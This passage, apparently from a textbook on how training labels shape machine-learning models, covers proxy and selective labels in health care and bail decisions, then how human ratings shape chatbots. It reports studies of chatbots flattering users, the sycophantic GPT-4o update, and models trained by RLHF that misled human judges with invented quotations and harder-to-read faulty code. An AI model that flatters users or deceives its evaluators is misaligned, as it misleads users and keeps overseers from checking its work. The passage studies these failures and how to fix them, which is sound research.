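According to the study's summary, correcting this would raise the share of Black patients who get extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. The second figure comes from a simulation in which the researchers took the group above the 97th percentile and kept replacing healthier white patients near the cut-off with sicker Black patients from just below it, until the patients at the margin were equally sick. The simulation used the illnesses that patients turned out to have, which a real score would have to predict.

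They also trained three new models on the hospital's data, each with a different label. The table describes the 3% of patients whom each model ranked highest.

| Label used in training | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
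| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

These are better estimates of what a new label can achieve. Changing the label nearly doubled the share of Black patients but left it far below 46.5%.

Doctors reviewed patients who scored above the 55th percentile and could recommend them for the programme, but this hardly corrected the score. Of those enrolled, 19.2% were Black. The share would have been 18.3% if the hospital had picked patients at random from each level of the score.

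### Doctors' grades and patients' pain

Two members of that team later helped study a case in which people had supplied both possible labels. Radiologists grade knee arthritis from X-rays on a five-level scale developed decades ago in studies of white British patients. Patients can also rate their own pain in a questionnaire scored from 0 to 100. Black patients report more pain than other patients with the same grade. Either the extra pain has a cause outside the knee, such as stress, or the grade misses something inside the knee.

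The researchers trained a neural network on 25,049 X-ray records from 2,877 patients, with reported pain as the main label, and tested it on 1,295 other patients. In the test group, Black patients' pain was 10.6 points worse on average. Among patients with the same grade, the difference was 9.7 points, so the grade accounted for only 9% of the original difference. Among patients to whom the network gave the same score, the difference was 6.1 points, so the network accounted for 43%. The network also accounted for more of the extra pain of patients with low incomes (32%, against 16% for the grade) and of those without a college degree (30%, against 8%).

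The study doesn't isolate the effect of changing the training label, because the researchers compared the network with the radiologists' own grades and had also trained it to predict those grades as a secondary task. But a similar network trained only on the grades reproduced them closely, so it would presumably have missed much of what the grades leave out.

The network also predicted pain better than the grade did within each racial group, so it was not simply recognising patients' race. When its training set included no Black patients, it accounted for 2.3 times as much of the racial difference in pain as the grade did, compared with 4.9 times for mixed training sets of the same size. Its predictions for individuals were poor, because the network explained only 16% of the variation in pain and the grade 10%. The researchers could not tell which features of the knee the network was using.

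Reported pain is an imperfect label for joint damage, since stress and isolation also affect it. The label probably worked because a knee X-ray contains few clues about a patient's stress, so the network had little chance to learn how stress affects reported pain. Insurance claims, by contrast, contain many clues about how much care a person tends to get.

### When an extra input makes the predictions worse

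Data scientists often give a model every input they have, expecting it to use the helpful ones and ignore the rest. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, show that this can make the model worse when the label is a proxy.

Their main example is predicting crime from arrests. Suppose two people each had two arrests last year. Police catch half of all offences in Ann's neighbourhood and a fifth of those in Bob's, so Ann probably committed about four offences and Bob about ten. Suppose also that neighbourhood has no effect on how much people offend, and that everyone's number of offences moves halfway towards an average of six the next year. Ann will then commit five offences and Bob eight, but police will arrest Ann 2.5 times on average and Bob only 1.6 times. A model that uses only past arrests gives them the same score. Adding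 neighbourhood improves the model's predictions of arrests but makes it wrongly rank Ann as the more likely offender.

Let $X$ be the inputs a model already has and $Z$ an extra one. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues prove that the model predicts the target better without $Z$ if, among people with the same $X$, $Z$ is correlated with the proxy in one direction and with the target in the other, or is uncorrelated with the target. This version of the result assumes that the prediction changes linearly with $Z$. In the example, among people with the same arrest record, heavier policing goes with more arrests but fewer offences.

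Their more general result, slightly rearranged, gives the change in average squared error on the target when the project adds $Z$:

$$E\big[\mathrm{Var}(\hat y_{XZ} \mid X)\big] - 2\,E\big[\mathrm{Cov}(\hat y_{XZ},\, y \mid X)\big]$$

where $\hat y_{XZ}$ is the prediction with both inputs. The variance measures how far $Z$ moves the predictions among people with the same $X$, and it can only add to the error. The covariance measures how well those movements follow the target. When $Z$ enters linearly with the same effect everywhere, it follows that adding $Z$ helps only if its effect on the target is more than half its effect on the proxy. So an input can do harm even when it points in the right direction.

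For the forum, $Z$ could be whether a thread is busy. Suppose half of a set of similarly worded comments are in busy threads, where readers report 50% of them, and half are in quiet threads, where readers report 10%. A model that doesn't use $Z$ predicts 30% for every comment. If 35% of the busy-thread comments and 25% of the quiet-thread ones are really insults, that prediction is off by 5 points in each case. A model that uses $Z$ predicts 50% and 10%, which is off by 15 points in each case. Using $Z$ would help only if the true rates differed by more than 20 points.

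If the proxy differs from the target only by independent random noise, more inputs do generally help, as the usual theory assumes.

Zanger-Tishler and colleagues tested the idea on an artificial dataset that Obermeyer and colleagues had released to imitate their hospital records. They compared two models that predicted costs, one with 150 inputs and the other with only the 128 that described current health, without past costs or demographics. Whatever the size of the programme, the smaller model found more of the patients who would have at least three chronic diseases the next year, and it selected more Black patients. The project could therefore reduce the harm without changing the label.

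Nobody can run the same test for crime, because many offences go unrecorded. The researchers had data on 25,918 people arrested for felonies, but they had to simulate who would offend again. Leaving out the neighbourhood helped if they assumed that people arrested in heavily policed areas were less likely to reoffend than others of the same age and record, but hurt if they assumed that these people were sufficiently more likely to reoffend. The arrest data can't settle which assumption is right, so the condition is hardest to check for crime, where the proxy is most worrying.

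### Outcomes that earlier decisions hide

Sometimes the label is missing for a whole class of people. A judge finds out whether defendants return to court only for those granted bail, and never learns what the jailed defendants would have done. *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017) calls labels *selective* when earlier decisions determine which outcomes anybody observes. Lenders have the same problem because they see repayments only from people who got loans. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) cites findings that testing a credit model only on approved applicants misstates how accurate and fair it is for all applicants.

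Suppose 100 defendants look identical in the court's records. The judge notices that 40 of them have brought supportive relatives, releases those 40, and jails the rest. Of the 40, 10% fail to return to court. Of the other 60, half would have failed to return if released. A model trained on the released defendants predicts a 10% risk for anyone with the same record. If the court relied on that prediction and released all 100, 34% would fail to return.

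The model would be fine if the judge had relied only on the recorded information and had released at least some defendants of every kind. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) gets exact answers under assumptions like these, but only a range of possible answers when the judge may have seen something that the records omit. In the example, four of the 40 released defendants failed to return, and nobody knows whether the other 60 would have returned, so the failure rate for all 100 could be anything from 4% to 64%.

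Differences between judges can narrow this range. Suppose cases reach judges roughly at random, and a lenient judge releases 90 of every 100 defendants while a strict one releases 80. The researcher has the model choose the ten riskiest of the lenient judge's 90 to jail, then compares the failure rate of the remaining 80 with that of the strict judge's 80. This requires only the outcomes of released defendants, which are known. However, it can't evaluate a policy that releases more people than the most lenient judge does.

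*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) used the near-random assignment of cases in New York City to estimate that an algorithm could reduce crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or reduce jailing by up to 41.9% without increasing crime.

A judge who departs from the algorithm's ranking isn't necessarily making a mistake, though. The UChicago Crime Lab (2024) points out that judges may have other aims or additional information, and it re-analysed the same New York data using a method by the economist Ashesh Rambachan that allows for both. According to Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions*, Rambachan estimates that at least 20% of the city's judges make systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct. This supports the claim that there is room for improvement, but not the much stronger claim that an algorithm should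 replace every judge.

Experts can also fill in the missing labels. De-Arteaga (2018) proposes this for cases on which experts consistently agree, which works only if they aren't all making the same mistake. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) has experts judge whether patients would have recovered neurologically when treatment decisions left the outcome unknown. It evaluates models separately on these patients and on those with known outcomes, which is sensible because the experts' labels are guesses.

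The problem can grow once a model makes the decisions, because those decisions determine which labels the next model learns from. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) gives a mathematical example in which people also change in response to the model. In that example, repeatedly training on accepted cases alone can produce a model arbitrarily far from the one that the same training would settle on if every outcome were visible.

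Labels for predicting which forum comments start quarrels are selective too, since a comment that moderators delete at once gets no replies. If the forum's operators only want to find insults, they can avoid the problem by saving copies of deleted comments and having people label a random sample of everything posted.

### Choosing a better label

Obermeyer and colleagues argue, with some good evidence, that biases of this kind can be fixed by changing the label, without a new training method. The score's manufacturer repeated their analysis on about 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than white patients with the same scores. The researchers and the manufacturer then tried a label that combined health with costs, and the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758.

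To compare candidate labels, a team can train one model on each and test all the models on the outcomes it cares about, as in the table of hospital models. Testing each model only on its own label would reveal little about which label is better, because a model can predict a bad label very well. The team therefore needs some measure closer to the target, but not necessarily for everyone. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues suggest collecting the true label for a small group, which may be too small for training but large enough to compare choices.

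*Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (Gulamali, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) describes a quicker check called AEquity. It uses an autoencoder, a network trained to compress data and then reconstruct them. For each candidate label, the researchers take the patients it marks as high-risk and measure how fast the reconstruction error falls as the network gets more examples. From this they estimate how many examples the network needs to learn what those patients are like. If the estimates for Black and white patients differ, the label is probably selecting different kinds of patients in the two groups.

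They tried this on 1,024 patients, 3% of the released hospital data. With total costs as the label, the two groups' scores differed by 0.47 on a base-2 logarithmic scale, which means one group needed about 39% more examples than the other. With active chronic conditions as the label, the difference was too small to distinguish from zero. Using AEquity therefore led to the same choice of label as the much larger study.

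That is useful as a warning, but it doesn't measure whether a label captures the target. It could miss a label that misrepresents both groups in the same way, or flag a correct label because the groups have different illnesses. In a national health survey, Gulamali and colleagues found a smaller difference for death within five years (0.60) than for death within one year (1.00), so they preferred the five-year label. But the two labels answer different questions, and a programme for patients in immediate danger needs the one-year label. Gulamali and colleagues acknowledge that the method needs trustworthy reference labels and can't identify what causes a difference.

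Every replacement label also differs in some way from what the hospital wants to measure. A chronic condition enters the records only after somebody diagnoses it, so people who see doctors less often may look healthier than they are. The same problem helped make costs misleading, though it affects blood tests less. The hospital wants to find the patients whom the programme would help most, and even a perfect measure of illness would not quite identify them, because the programme may not be able to help the sickest patients.

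The forum has a similar choice between user reports, crowdworkers' labels and moderators' past removals. Reports depend on who reads a thread, crowdworkers' labels depend on which dialects they know, and past removals depend on which comments moderators happened to see. To compare models trained on these labels, the forum can have its moderators carefully judge a modest random sample of comments, plus extra comments on which the models disagree, and see which model comes closest to their judgments. As with labellers' mistakes, unpredictable errors do less harm than predictable ones, so a label that is wrong more often may still be the better choice if its errors are less predictable.

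## What do chatbots learn from people's ratings and example answers?

Suppose the forum wants a chatbot to answer members' questions about its rules. A language model that has only learned to continue ordinary text might respond to a question with more questions, so developers train it further on people's example answers and comparisons of answers. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), ChatGPT's model first learns from ideal answers that people or other models wrote, then goes through reinforcement learning with several sources of reward.

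An example answer is really a long series of labels. At each point, the item is the question plus the answer so far, and the label is the word that the writer put next. The loss is cross-entropy, added up over the words:

$$-\sum_t \log p_\theta(w_t \mid x, w_1, \dots, w_{t-1})$$

where $x$ is the question and $w_t$ is the $t$-th word of the answer. With unlimited examples, the model would converge on how often writers choose each next word, so it learns their tone and habits along with their facts.

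### How comparisons become a reward

A reward model takes a question and an answer and gives a single number, the reward. Nobody supplies that number as a label. Developers usually infer it with the *Bradley–Terry model*, which assumes that the chance of a labeller choosing answer A over answer B depends only on the difference between their rewards:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)}+e^{r(B)}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(A)-r(B))}}$$

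If the labeller chose A, the loss is $-\log P(A \text{ beats } B)$. This is the same cross-entropy that trains the insult classifier. The item is now a pair of answers, and the label is the one the labeller chose. The best prediction is again the share $q$ of labellers who choose A, which means that

$$r(A)-r(B)=\ln\frac{q}{1-q}$$

The reward therefore measures how reliably people pick one answer over another, not how much better it is. If 99 people in 100 choose A because B has a spelling mistake, the gap between their rewards is 4.6. If B contains dangerous advice that many readers overlook, and only 60 in 100 choose A, the gap is 0.41.

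Reinforcement learning then works much as it does for mathematics problems, except that the reward comes from the reward model instead of an answer key. Developers usually add a penalty for moving too far from the original model. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse the ideal result of this process, which is

$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{\beta r(x,y)}$$

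Here $\pi_0$ is the original model's chance of giving answer $y$ to question $x$, $\pi$ is the trained model's chance, and $\beta$ is how strongly training favours high-reward answers. Suppose A and B are the only two answers and start out equally likely, and six in ten labellers prefer A. The trained chatbot gives A 60% of the time if $\beta$ is 1, 88% if it is 5 and 98% if it is 10. A modest majority of labellers can therefore lead the chatbot to give the same answer almost every time. Best-of-N, which generates several answers and keeps the one with the highest reward, has a similar effect.

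### When people want different things

Suppose answer A briefly explains the forum's rules, and answer B is longer and also explains how to appeal a ban. Six in ten members find A more useful, by 1 unit on some scale. The other four have been banned and find B more useful, by 10 units.

| Members | Share | Value of A | Value of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| In good standing | 60% | 1 | 0 |
| Banned | 40% | 0 | 10 |
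| Average | | 0.6 | 4 |

If each person chooses the answer they prefer, A wins 60% of the comparisons and its reward is higher than B's by $\ln 1.5$, or about 0.41. The rewards don't reflect that B is worth far more on average, because the labels record which answer each person preferred but not how much it mattered to them.

In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use the term *hidden context* for facts that affect a labeller's choice but are missing from the reward model's input, such as whether someone has been banned. In their example, a company trains a college-admissions chatbot on feedback from its customers, most of whom come from well-off families. These customers would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students pay for college, so the chatbot learns to mention them less. Hidden context also includes labellers'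 passing moods and the different instructions they may have followed.

If every pair of answers is compared equally often, the reward model provably ranks answers by *Borda count*, a voting rule that scores each answer by the average share of comparisons it wins. Adding a third answer can therefore change the order of the first two. Suppose the forum adds a poor answer, C. The members in good standing rank the three A, B, C, and the banned members rank them B, C, A. Answer A wins 60% of its comparisons with each of the others. Answer B wins 40% against A and 100% against C, an average of 70%, so B now gets the higher reward, although nobody has changed their mind about A or B. The change favours the more valuable answer here, but only because of which poor answer the forum added.

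The ranking matches average value when hidden context adds the same kind of variation to every answer. But Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the average from comparisons alone. Numerical ratings could, if one person's 10 means the same as another's. The researchers also warn that giving full weight to the people with the most extreme preferences can be dangerous.

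Inconsistent choices partly reveal how strongly people feel, because someone with a weak preference will often pick the other answer. If each member's choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula, A wins only 44% of the comparisons and B gets the higher reward. But if the members in good standing prefer A by 3 units instead of 1, A wins 57% and gets the higher reward, although B's average value is still higher, at 4 against 1.8. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) proves that, in general, comparisons contain too little information to maximise the average value for people who differ, even when they choose according to Bradley–Terry.

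Siththaranjan and colleagues propose fixing this by having the reward model give each answer a range of possible rewards instead of one number. They tested it on HH-RLHF, a collection from the AI company Anthropic in which labellers judged half the pairs of answers by which was more helpful and the other half by which was less harmful. The data given to the reward model didn't show which criterion the labellers had used. The test used *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. An ordinary reward model scored the harmful answer above the safe one for 25.1% of these prompts. The model with ranges did so for 32.1% when the researchers used each answer's average reward, but for 13.4% when they used a reward near the bottom of its range. With the low-end scores, accuracy at picking the more helpful answer to harmless prompts fell only from 68.2% to 66.2%.

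So the method can detect conflicting standards and make the chatbot more cautious about them. Because it still learns from comparisons alone, it could show the forum that members disagree about the long answer but not that banned members need it ten times as much.

Other researchers drop the single reward. *Nash learning* looks for a mixture of answers that no other mixture beats more than half the time. *Asymptotic Universal Alignment* (2026) and *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (2026) discuss it as a way to handle circular preferences, in which people as a group prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. One number per answer can't represent circular preferences. But in the forum's case, Nash learning would still favour the short answer, because six people in ten prefer it.

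### Do people reward agreement?

After moderators remove a member's comment, the member asks the chatbot, "'Nice work, genius' wasn't an insult, was it?" One answer agrees, and the other explains why the comment broke the rule. *Sycophancy* is the tendency to agree with users or flatter them at the expense of the truth.

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, found sycophancy in all five chatbots they tested. When a user responded to a correct answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. To find out whether labellers' choices encourage sycophancy, they took 15,000 pairs of answers from the helpfulness half of HH-RLHF and had GPT-4 compare each pair on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful or more empathetic. They then predicted the labellers' choices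 from those features. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors, and truthfulness also made an answer more likely to be chosen, though no single feature changed that likelihood by more than about six percentage points.

The researchers also wrote prompts in which a user states one of 266 common misconceptions. Crowdworkers chose between an answer that agreed with the user and one that corrected the user and explained why. They usually chose the correction, but less reliably for harder misconceptions. The reward model for Claude 2, which was trained partly on human choices, scored the agreeing answer higher for almost half of the hardest misconceptions. When the correction came without an explanation, it scored the agreeing answer higher 95% of the time. The test was severe because the researchers had picked the most persuasive of 4,096 agreeing answers and the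 crowdworkers could not look anything up.

Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, point out that agreeing with users is often right because users are often right. They used an AI grader on three collections of human choices to judge how agreeable each answer was and whether the user's claim was valid. The grader matched people's judgements about 92% of the time on two sets of test items.

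| Collection | Who chose | Chosen answer was more agreeable | Chosen answer was less agreeable | Difference | Difference for invalid moral or personal claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers in the role of the user | 35.5% | 24.9% | +10.6 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | Visitors to a website, judging answers to their own questions | 28.4% | 19.8% | +8.6 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | People in five countries | 15.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 | −2.3 |

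The two answers in the remaining pairs were equally agreeable. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data weaken the simple explanation that people generally prefer flattery and chatbots learn it from them. The last column supports this conclusion, because the three groups differ widely on the claims that needed correcting.

The small overall differences could still have a large effect on a trained chatbot. When two answers in HH-RLHF differed in how agreeable they were, people chose the more agreeable one 59% of the time. That is close to the 60% majority that strong training can turn into 98%. The comparison is rough because agreeable answers may also be better in other ways, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues did not train a chatbot on these choices.

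Shapira and colleagues show that, under gentle training, sycophancy rises if agreeing answers have a higher average reward than correcting ones. This depends on the average of $\ln(q/(1-q))$ over pairs with one answer of each kind, where $q$ is the probability that a labeller chooses the agreeing answer. Suppose 60% of labellers choose agreement in nine pairs out of ten, and 99% choose the correction in the tenth. The average is 0.9 × 0.41 − 0.1 × 4.60, or about −0.09, so correcting answers get a slightly higher average reward even though most labellers prefer agreement in most of the pairs.

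To measure how often reward models score agreement above correction, researchers generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each of many questions in which the user pressed a wrong view, and scored them with public reward models. The agreeing answers had the higher average reward on 30% to 40% of the questions. Choosing the highest-scoring of N answers made sycophancy more common on those questions as N grew, and less common on the rest.

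This may explain why the evidence on training is mixed. Sharma and colleagues found that the best-of-N method with Claude 2's reward model reduced two kinds of sycophancy, while reinforcement learning increased one of those kinds and a third. The model was already sycophantic before reinforcement learning began, so ordinary text or example answers must have contributed.

Shapira and colleagues suspect the problem is worse when the person who asked the question also judges the answers, because people with a mistaken belief tend to choose answers that agree with it. The high figure for invalid claims in Chatbot Arena fits this explanation. But Chatbot Arena's overall difference is lower than HH-RLHF's, and the collections differ in many other ways, so the explanation remains a conjecture.

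### The GPT-4o update

Users who rate a chatbot's answers to their own questions are the extreme case. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of ChatGPT's models, that flattered users, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. The company began to withdraw it on 28 April.

Among other changes, the update had added a reward based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main source of reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The new model's results on standard tests looked good, and a small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy and released the update because of the users' approval, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

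This is a company's early assessment of its own mistake, and it doesn't separate the effect of the buttons from the effects of the other changes, such as how the model used its memory of past conversations. Still, the explanation is plausible, because people can like an answer at the time even if it is bad for them. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI promised to give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

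*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) cites a 2025 test of seven families of language models. A simple statement such as "I believe the answer is X" led the models to agree with a wrong belief 63.7% of the time on average. The most resistant family still agreed 46.6% of the time.

### Length and a confident tone

*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five public reward models, including the leader of a popular ranking, by changing the style of answers but not their content. Adding "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to correct answers lowered the models' accuracy at ranking those answers above wrong ones by an average of 22.6%. When both answers were wrong, all five models gave a higher score to the one that expressed no doubt. A chatbot trained on such rewards scores lower when it admits uncertainty, much as it does on tests that give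 no credit for "I don't know".

To test the effect of length, the researchers had a language model pad correct solutions to school mathematics problems from about 170 words to about 480. The oldest reward model favoured the padded solutions. Several newer ones, whose developers had tried to remove the preference for length, overcorrected and more often preferred a wrong solution when the correct one was padded.

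Fein and colleagues also looked at questions that a reward model could answer correctly by itself. When the user suggested a wrong answer, the models preferred it 24% to 63% of the time, and one of the newer models had the lowest rate. These tests measure what reward models favour, but not how much of that preference came from human labellers, because training data for reward models can include text and judgements from other AI systems.

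Fein and colleagues found a fairly simple fix for reward models' biases involving length and expressions of doubt. They measured the average difference in the reward model's internal activity between, for example, hedged and unhedged answers, and removed that component before the model calculated the reward. This reduced both biases, and accuracy on a general test stayed at around 70%. The fix didn't work for agreement, because removing the agreement component also made the models less likely to side with users who were right.

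Correcting one bias can also strengthen another. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites work by Beigi and colleagues in which a chatbot trained to exploit only a reward model's bias toward long answers, or only its bias toward agreement, got worse on both length and agreement. The paper adds that part of the preference for longer answers is legitimate, because they often contain more useful information.

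### Wrong answers that convince people

If people reward whatever looks correct, training might make a chatbot's mistakes harder to spot. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this on questions about long stories and on programming problems. They trained small language models by reinforcement learning and had people judge answers from before and after training. For the stories, 35 experienced readers saw the model's argument for one of two answers and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. For the programming problems, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether each program worked. Both groups earned more for correct judgements.

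| Task and source of reward | Change in approval (percentage points) | Wrong answers approved, before | Wrong answers approved, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, reward model for this task | +6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Stories, general reward model | +9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | +14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

After training, the models' answers were hardly more accurate, but the models supported wrong answers with more convincing invented quotations and more consistent arguments. Their faulty programs became harder to read and often passed all the tests that the students wrote. The students spent slightly longer on these programs than on the earlier ones, so they weren't putting in less effort.

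In ICLR Blogposts' *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll examined the original study's code. They found that during training, the model answering questions about stories received only about the first tenth of a typical story, which was too little to answer 86% to 88% of the questions. The reward model received none of the story, so it couldn't check the answers. Training could therefore improve little except how persuasive the answers were.

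They repeated the training with the general reward model, but gave both models the full story, used a newer language model and let it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they cut the stories again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, so most of the gain came from seeing the full story. They did not repeat the part with human judges or retest the other two set-ups, though they found that about a third of the programming problems had also been cut short.

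Wen and colleagues replied that they deliberately limited the reward model's information because human judges in earlier research couldn't read the whole story either. Some labelling work is like this, but those judges had other help, and the paper doesn't mention the restriction. The experiment is therefore good evidence that training can produce persuasive mistakes when whoever gives the reward can't check the facts, but poor evidence of how often this happens when they can. For the forum's chatbot, it would matter a great deal whether the labellers can consult the rules as they work.

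### Example answers that go beyond the model's knowledge

An example answer can teach a language model to make up facts even if the answer is true. Suppose a member of the forum's staff writes an answer stating who founded the forum and when, and this fact was not in the model's earlier training data. Training can lower the loss by storing the fact, but it can also do so by making the model more likely to give some name and date whenever a question asks for them. That tendency carries over to other questions.

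In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested this with PaLM 2, a Google language model, and short factual questions such as where a place is or who founded a company. They first asked the model each question 170 times, with different sample questions in the prompt, and classed a fact as unknown if the model never gave the right answer. They then trained copies of the model on sets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts.

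The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. If training stopped when accuracy on separate validation questions was highest, the unknown facts did almost no harm, because the model had learned few of them by then. With longer training, accuracy on new questions fell steadily. Accuracy fell by about 0.8 percentage points for each tenth of the training set made up of unknown facts the model had learned, and rose by about 0.7 points for each tenth made up of known facts it had learned.

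This training also made the model worse at recalling facts it already had. A copy trained only on unknown facts was tested on questions that the model had reliably answered correctly beforehand. It got 95.6% right at the best stopping point, but only 55.8% after 50 passes through the training set. Unknown facts lowered accuracy even on kinds of question that were absent from the training set, so the model had learned something broader than wrong answers to particular questions.

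Training the model on facts that it sometimes got right gave 43.6% accuracy on the whole test, compared with 40.5% for facts that it always got right. The first set seems to have taught the model to use knowledge that it could not reliably recall before.

Replacing the answers to unknown questions with "I don't know" worked better. In a training set with half known and half unknown facts, this raised accuracy on the questions the model chose to answer from 43.0% to 61.8%, and accuracy no longer fell with further training. But the model answered only 58.7% of the questions, so it got about 36% of all questions right, down from 43%, and about 22% wrong, down from 57%. Whether that is an improvement depends on how bad a wrong answer is compared with no answer.

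Later research broadly agrees. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) cites evidence that learning a new fact makes a model more likely to give the same answer in unrelated contexts, and that models answer unfamiliar questions by imitating the responses in training examples that involved unfamiliar facts. This would explain why "I don't know" is a useful label. According to Gekhman and colleagues, the developers of Meta's Llama 3 matched their example answers to what the model already knew. But Gekhman and colleagues studied only one model and very short answers. It is much harder to tell which statements in a long answer are new to the model.

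### Better labellers, better questions and checked facts

Expert labellers should help where crowdworkers can't spot a mistake, as with the harder misconceptions that Sharma and colleagues used. OpenAI's expert testers noticed that something was wrong with GPT-4o. But experience alone isn't enough. The students who judged programs for Wen and colleagues knew Python and still approved nearly half of the faulty programs that the model wrote after training. More time and better access to sources might help as much as more expertise. None of these studies compared a chatbot trained on experts' choices with one trained on crowdworkers' choices, so they don't show how much labellers' expertise matters.

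A developer can also write down what counts as a good answer. Sharma and colleagues put a request for truthful answers before each conversation that the Claude 2 reward model scored, and the answers it chose were less sycophantic. Poorly worded criteria can also do harm. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had an AI judge turn values such as supportiveness and social harmony into grading criteria, then trained a small Llama model on the judge's scores. The model agreed inappropriately 2.95 percentage points more often when the criteria emphasised these values than when they played them down. The effect is small, given that the researchers had picked 20 values for their potential to cause such agreement. Values picked at random had effects in both directions. The forum should still be careful with a criterion like "the answer is supportive", and say that a supportive answer can tell members they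 are wrong.

Recording disagreement helps only if the record includes what people disagree about. The forum could ask its labellers how much better one answer is than another, and keep separate results for members who have been banned. It could then decide openly how much weight to give those members, as a moderator does when choosing a jury. Recruiting more widely may also reduce the reward for agreement. Community Alignment, which recruited people from five countries, showed almost no such reward, though its questions also differed from those in the other two collections.

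The evidence most directly supports checking answers against facts. When Wen and colleagues rewarded a model for answers that were actually correct, it became more accurate and its mistakes misled people far less often. The replication by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll is consistent with this, since accuracy rose once the reward model could read the story. Such rewards depend on a reliable answer key, which many questions people ask chatbots don't have.

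A more limited use of facts is to subtract a penalty from the reward when an answer agrees with a user who is wrong. Shapira and colleagues calculate the smallest penalty that stops training from increasing sycophancy. With one agreeing and one correcting answer, it equals the difference between their rewards. They did not train a chatbot this way, but they cite a 2024 study by Papadatos and Freedman in which a similar penalty reduced sycophancy under best-of-N selection. The penalty is difficult to apply because a program has to recognise agreement, including implied agreement, and determine that the user is wrong. The forum could manage this for questions about how appeals work, because the answer is in its rules. But when a member asks whether a sarcastic comment was an insult, the penalty would depend on the same human judgements as the insult classifier.

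## When several rules fit the labels, which one does the model learn?

Suppose every insult in the forum's training set is in capitals, every other comment is in lower case, and all the labels are correct. A model that detects insults and a model that detects capitals would make the same predictions on every training comment, so they would have the same loss. They would also have the same test score if the test comments came from the same collection. They would differ only on comments unlike any in the collection, such as "you idiot" or "HAPPY BIRTHDAY".

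These rules fit the labels equally well, so which one the model learns depends on other features of training. For example, a simple model might start from a score of −4, add one amount if a comment contains insulting words and another if it is in capitals, and convert the total $s$ into a probability with the formula $1/(1+e^{-s})$. In the training set, insulting words and capitals always occur together, so the loss depends only on the sum of the two amounts. If training stops when the sum is 8, the model gives an insult in capitals a probability of 98% and a harmless lower-case comment 2%, however the 8 points are divided.

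| How training began | Points for insulting words | Points for capitals | Prediction for a lower-case insult | Prediction for a harmless comment in capitals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both weights at zero | 4 | 4 | 50% | 50% |
| Capitals weight 2 higher | 3 | 5 | 27% | 73% |
| Both weights at zero, capitals signal three times as strong | 0.8 | 7.2 | 4% | 96% |

When the two signals are equally strong, gradient descent moves both weights by the same amount at each step, so any initial difference between them remains. In the last row, the model's input for capitals is 3 instead of 1. Each step then moves the capitals weight three times as far, and each unit of that weight adds three times as much to the score, so capitals contribute nine times as many points as insulting words.

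Similar factors affect which rule a large network learns, though large networks are more complicated. The design of a model can exclude a rule. One version of BERT converts all text to lower case, so it could never learn to detect capitals. Pretraining also makes some features easier to use than others, and BERT's pretraining has presumably made insulting words easier to use. When several rules remain about equally easy to learn, the random starting values can determine which one the model learns.

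Once somebody notices the tie, the forum can break it by adding lower-case insults and harmless comments in capitals to the training data, because the capitals rule would then have a higher loss.

### Equally accurate models that behave differently

A training procedure is *underspecified* if it can produce many models that do equally well on test data of the same kind as the training data but behave differently on other kinds of data. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) investigated how common this is in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. They trained the same models repeatedly, changing only the random seed, the number that determines the random choices in training.

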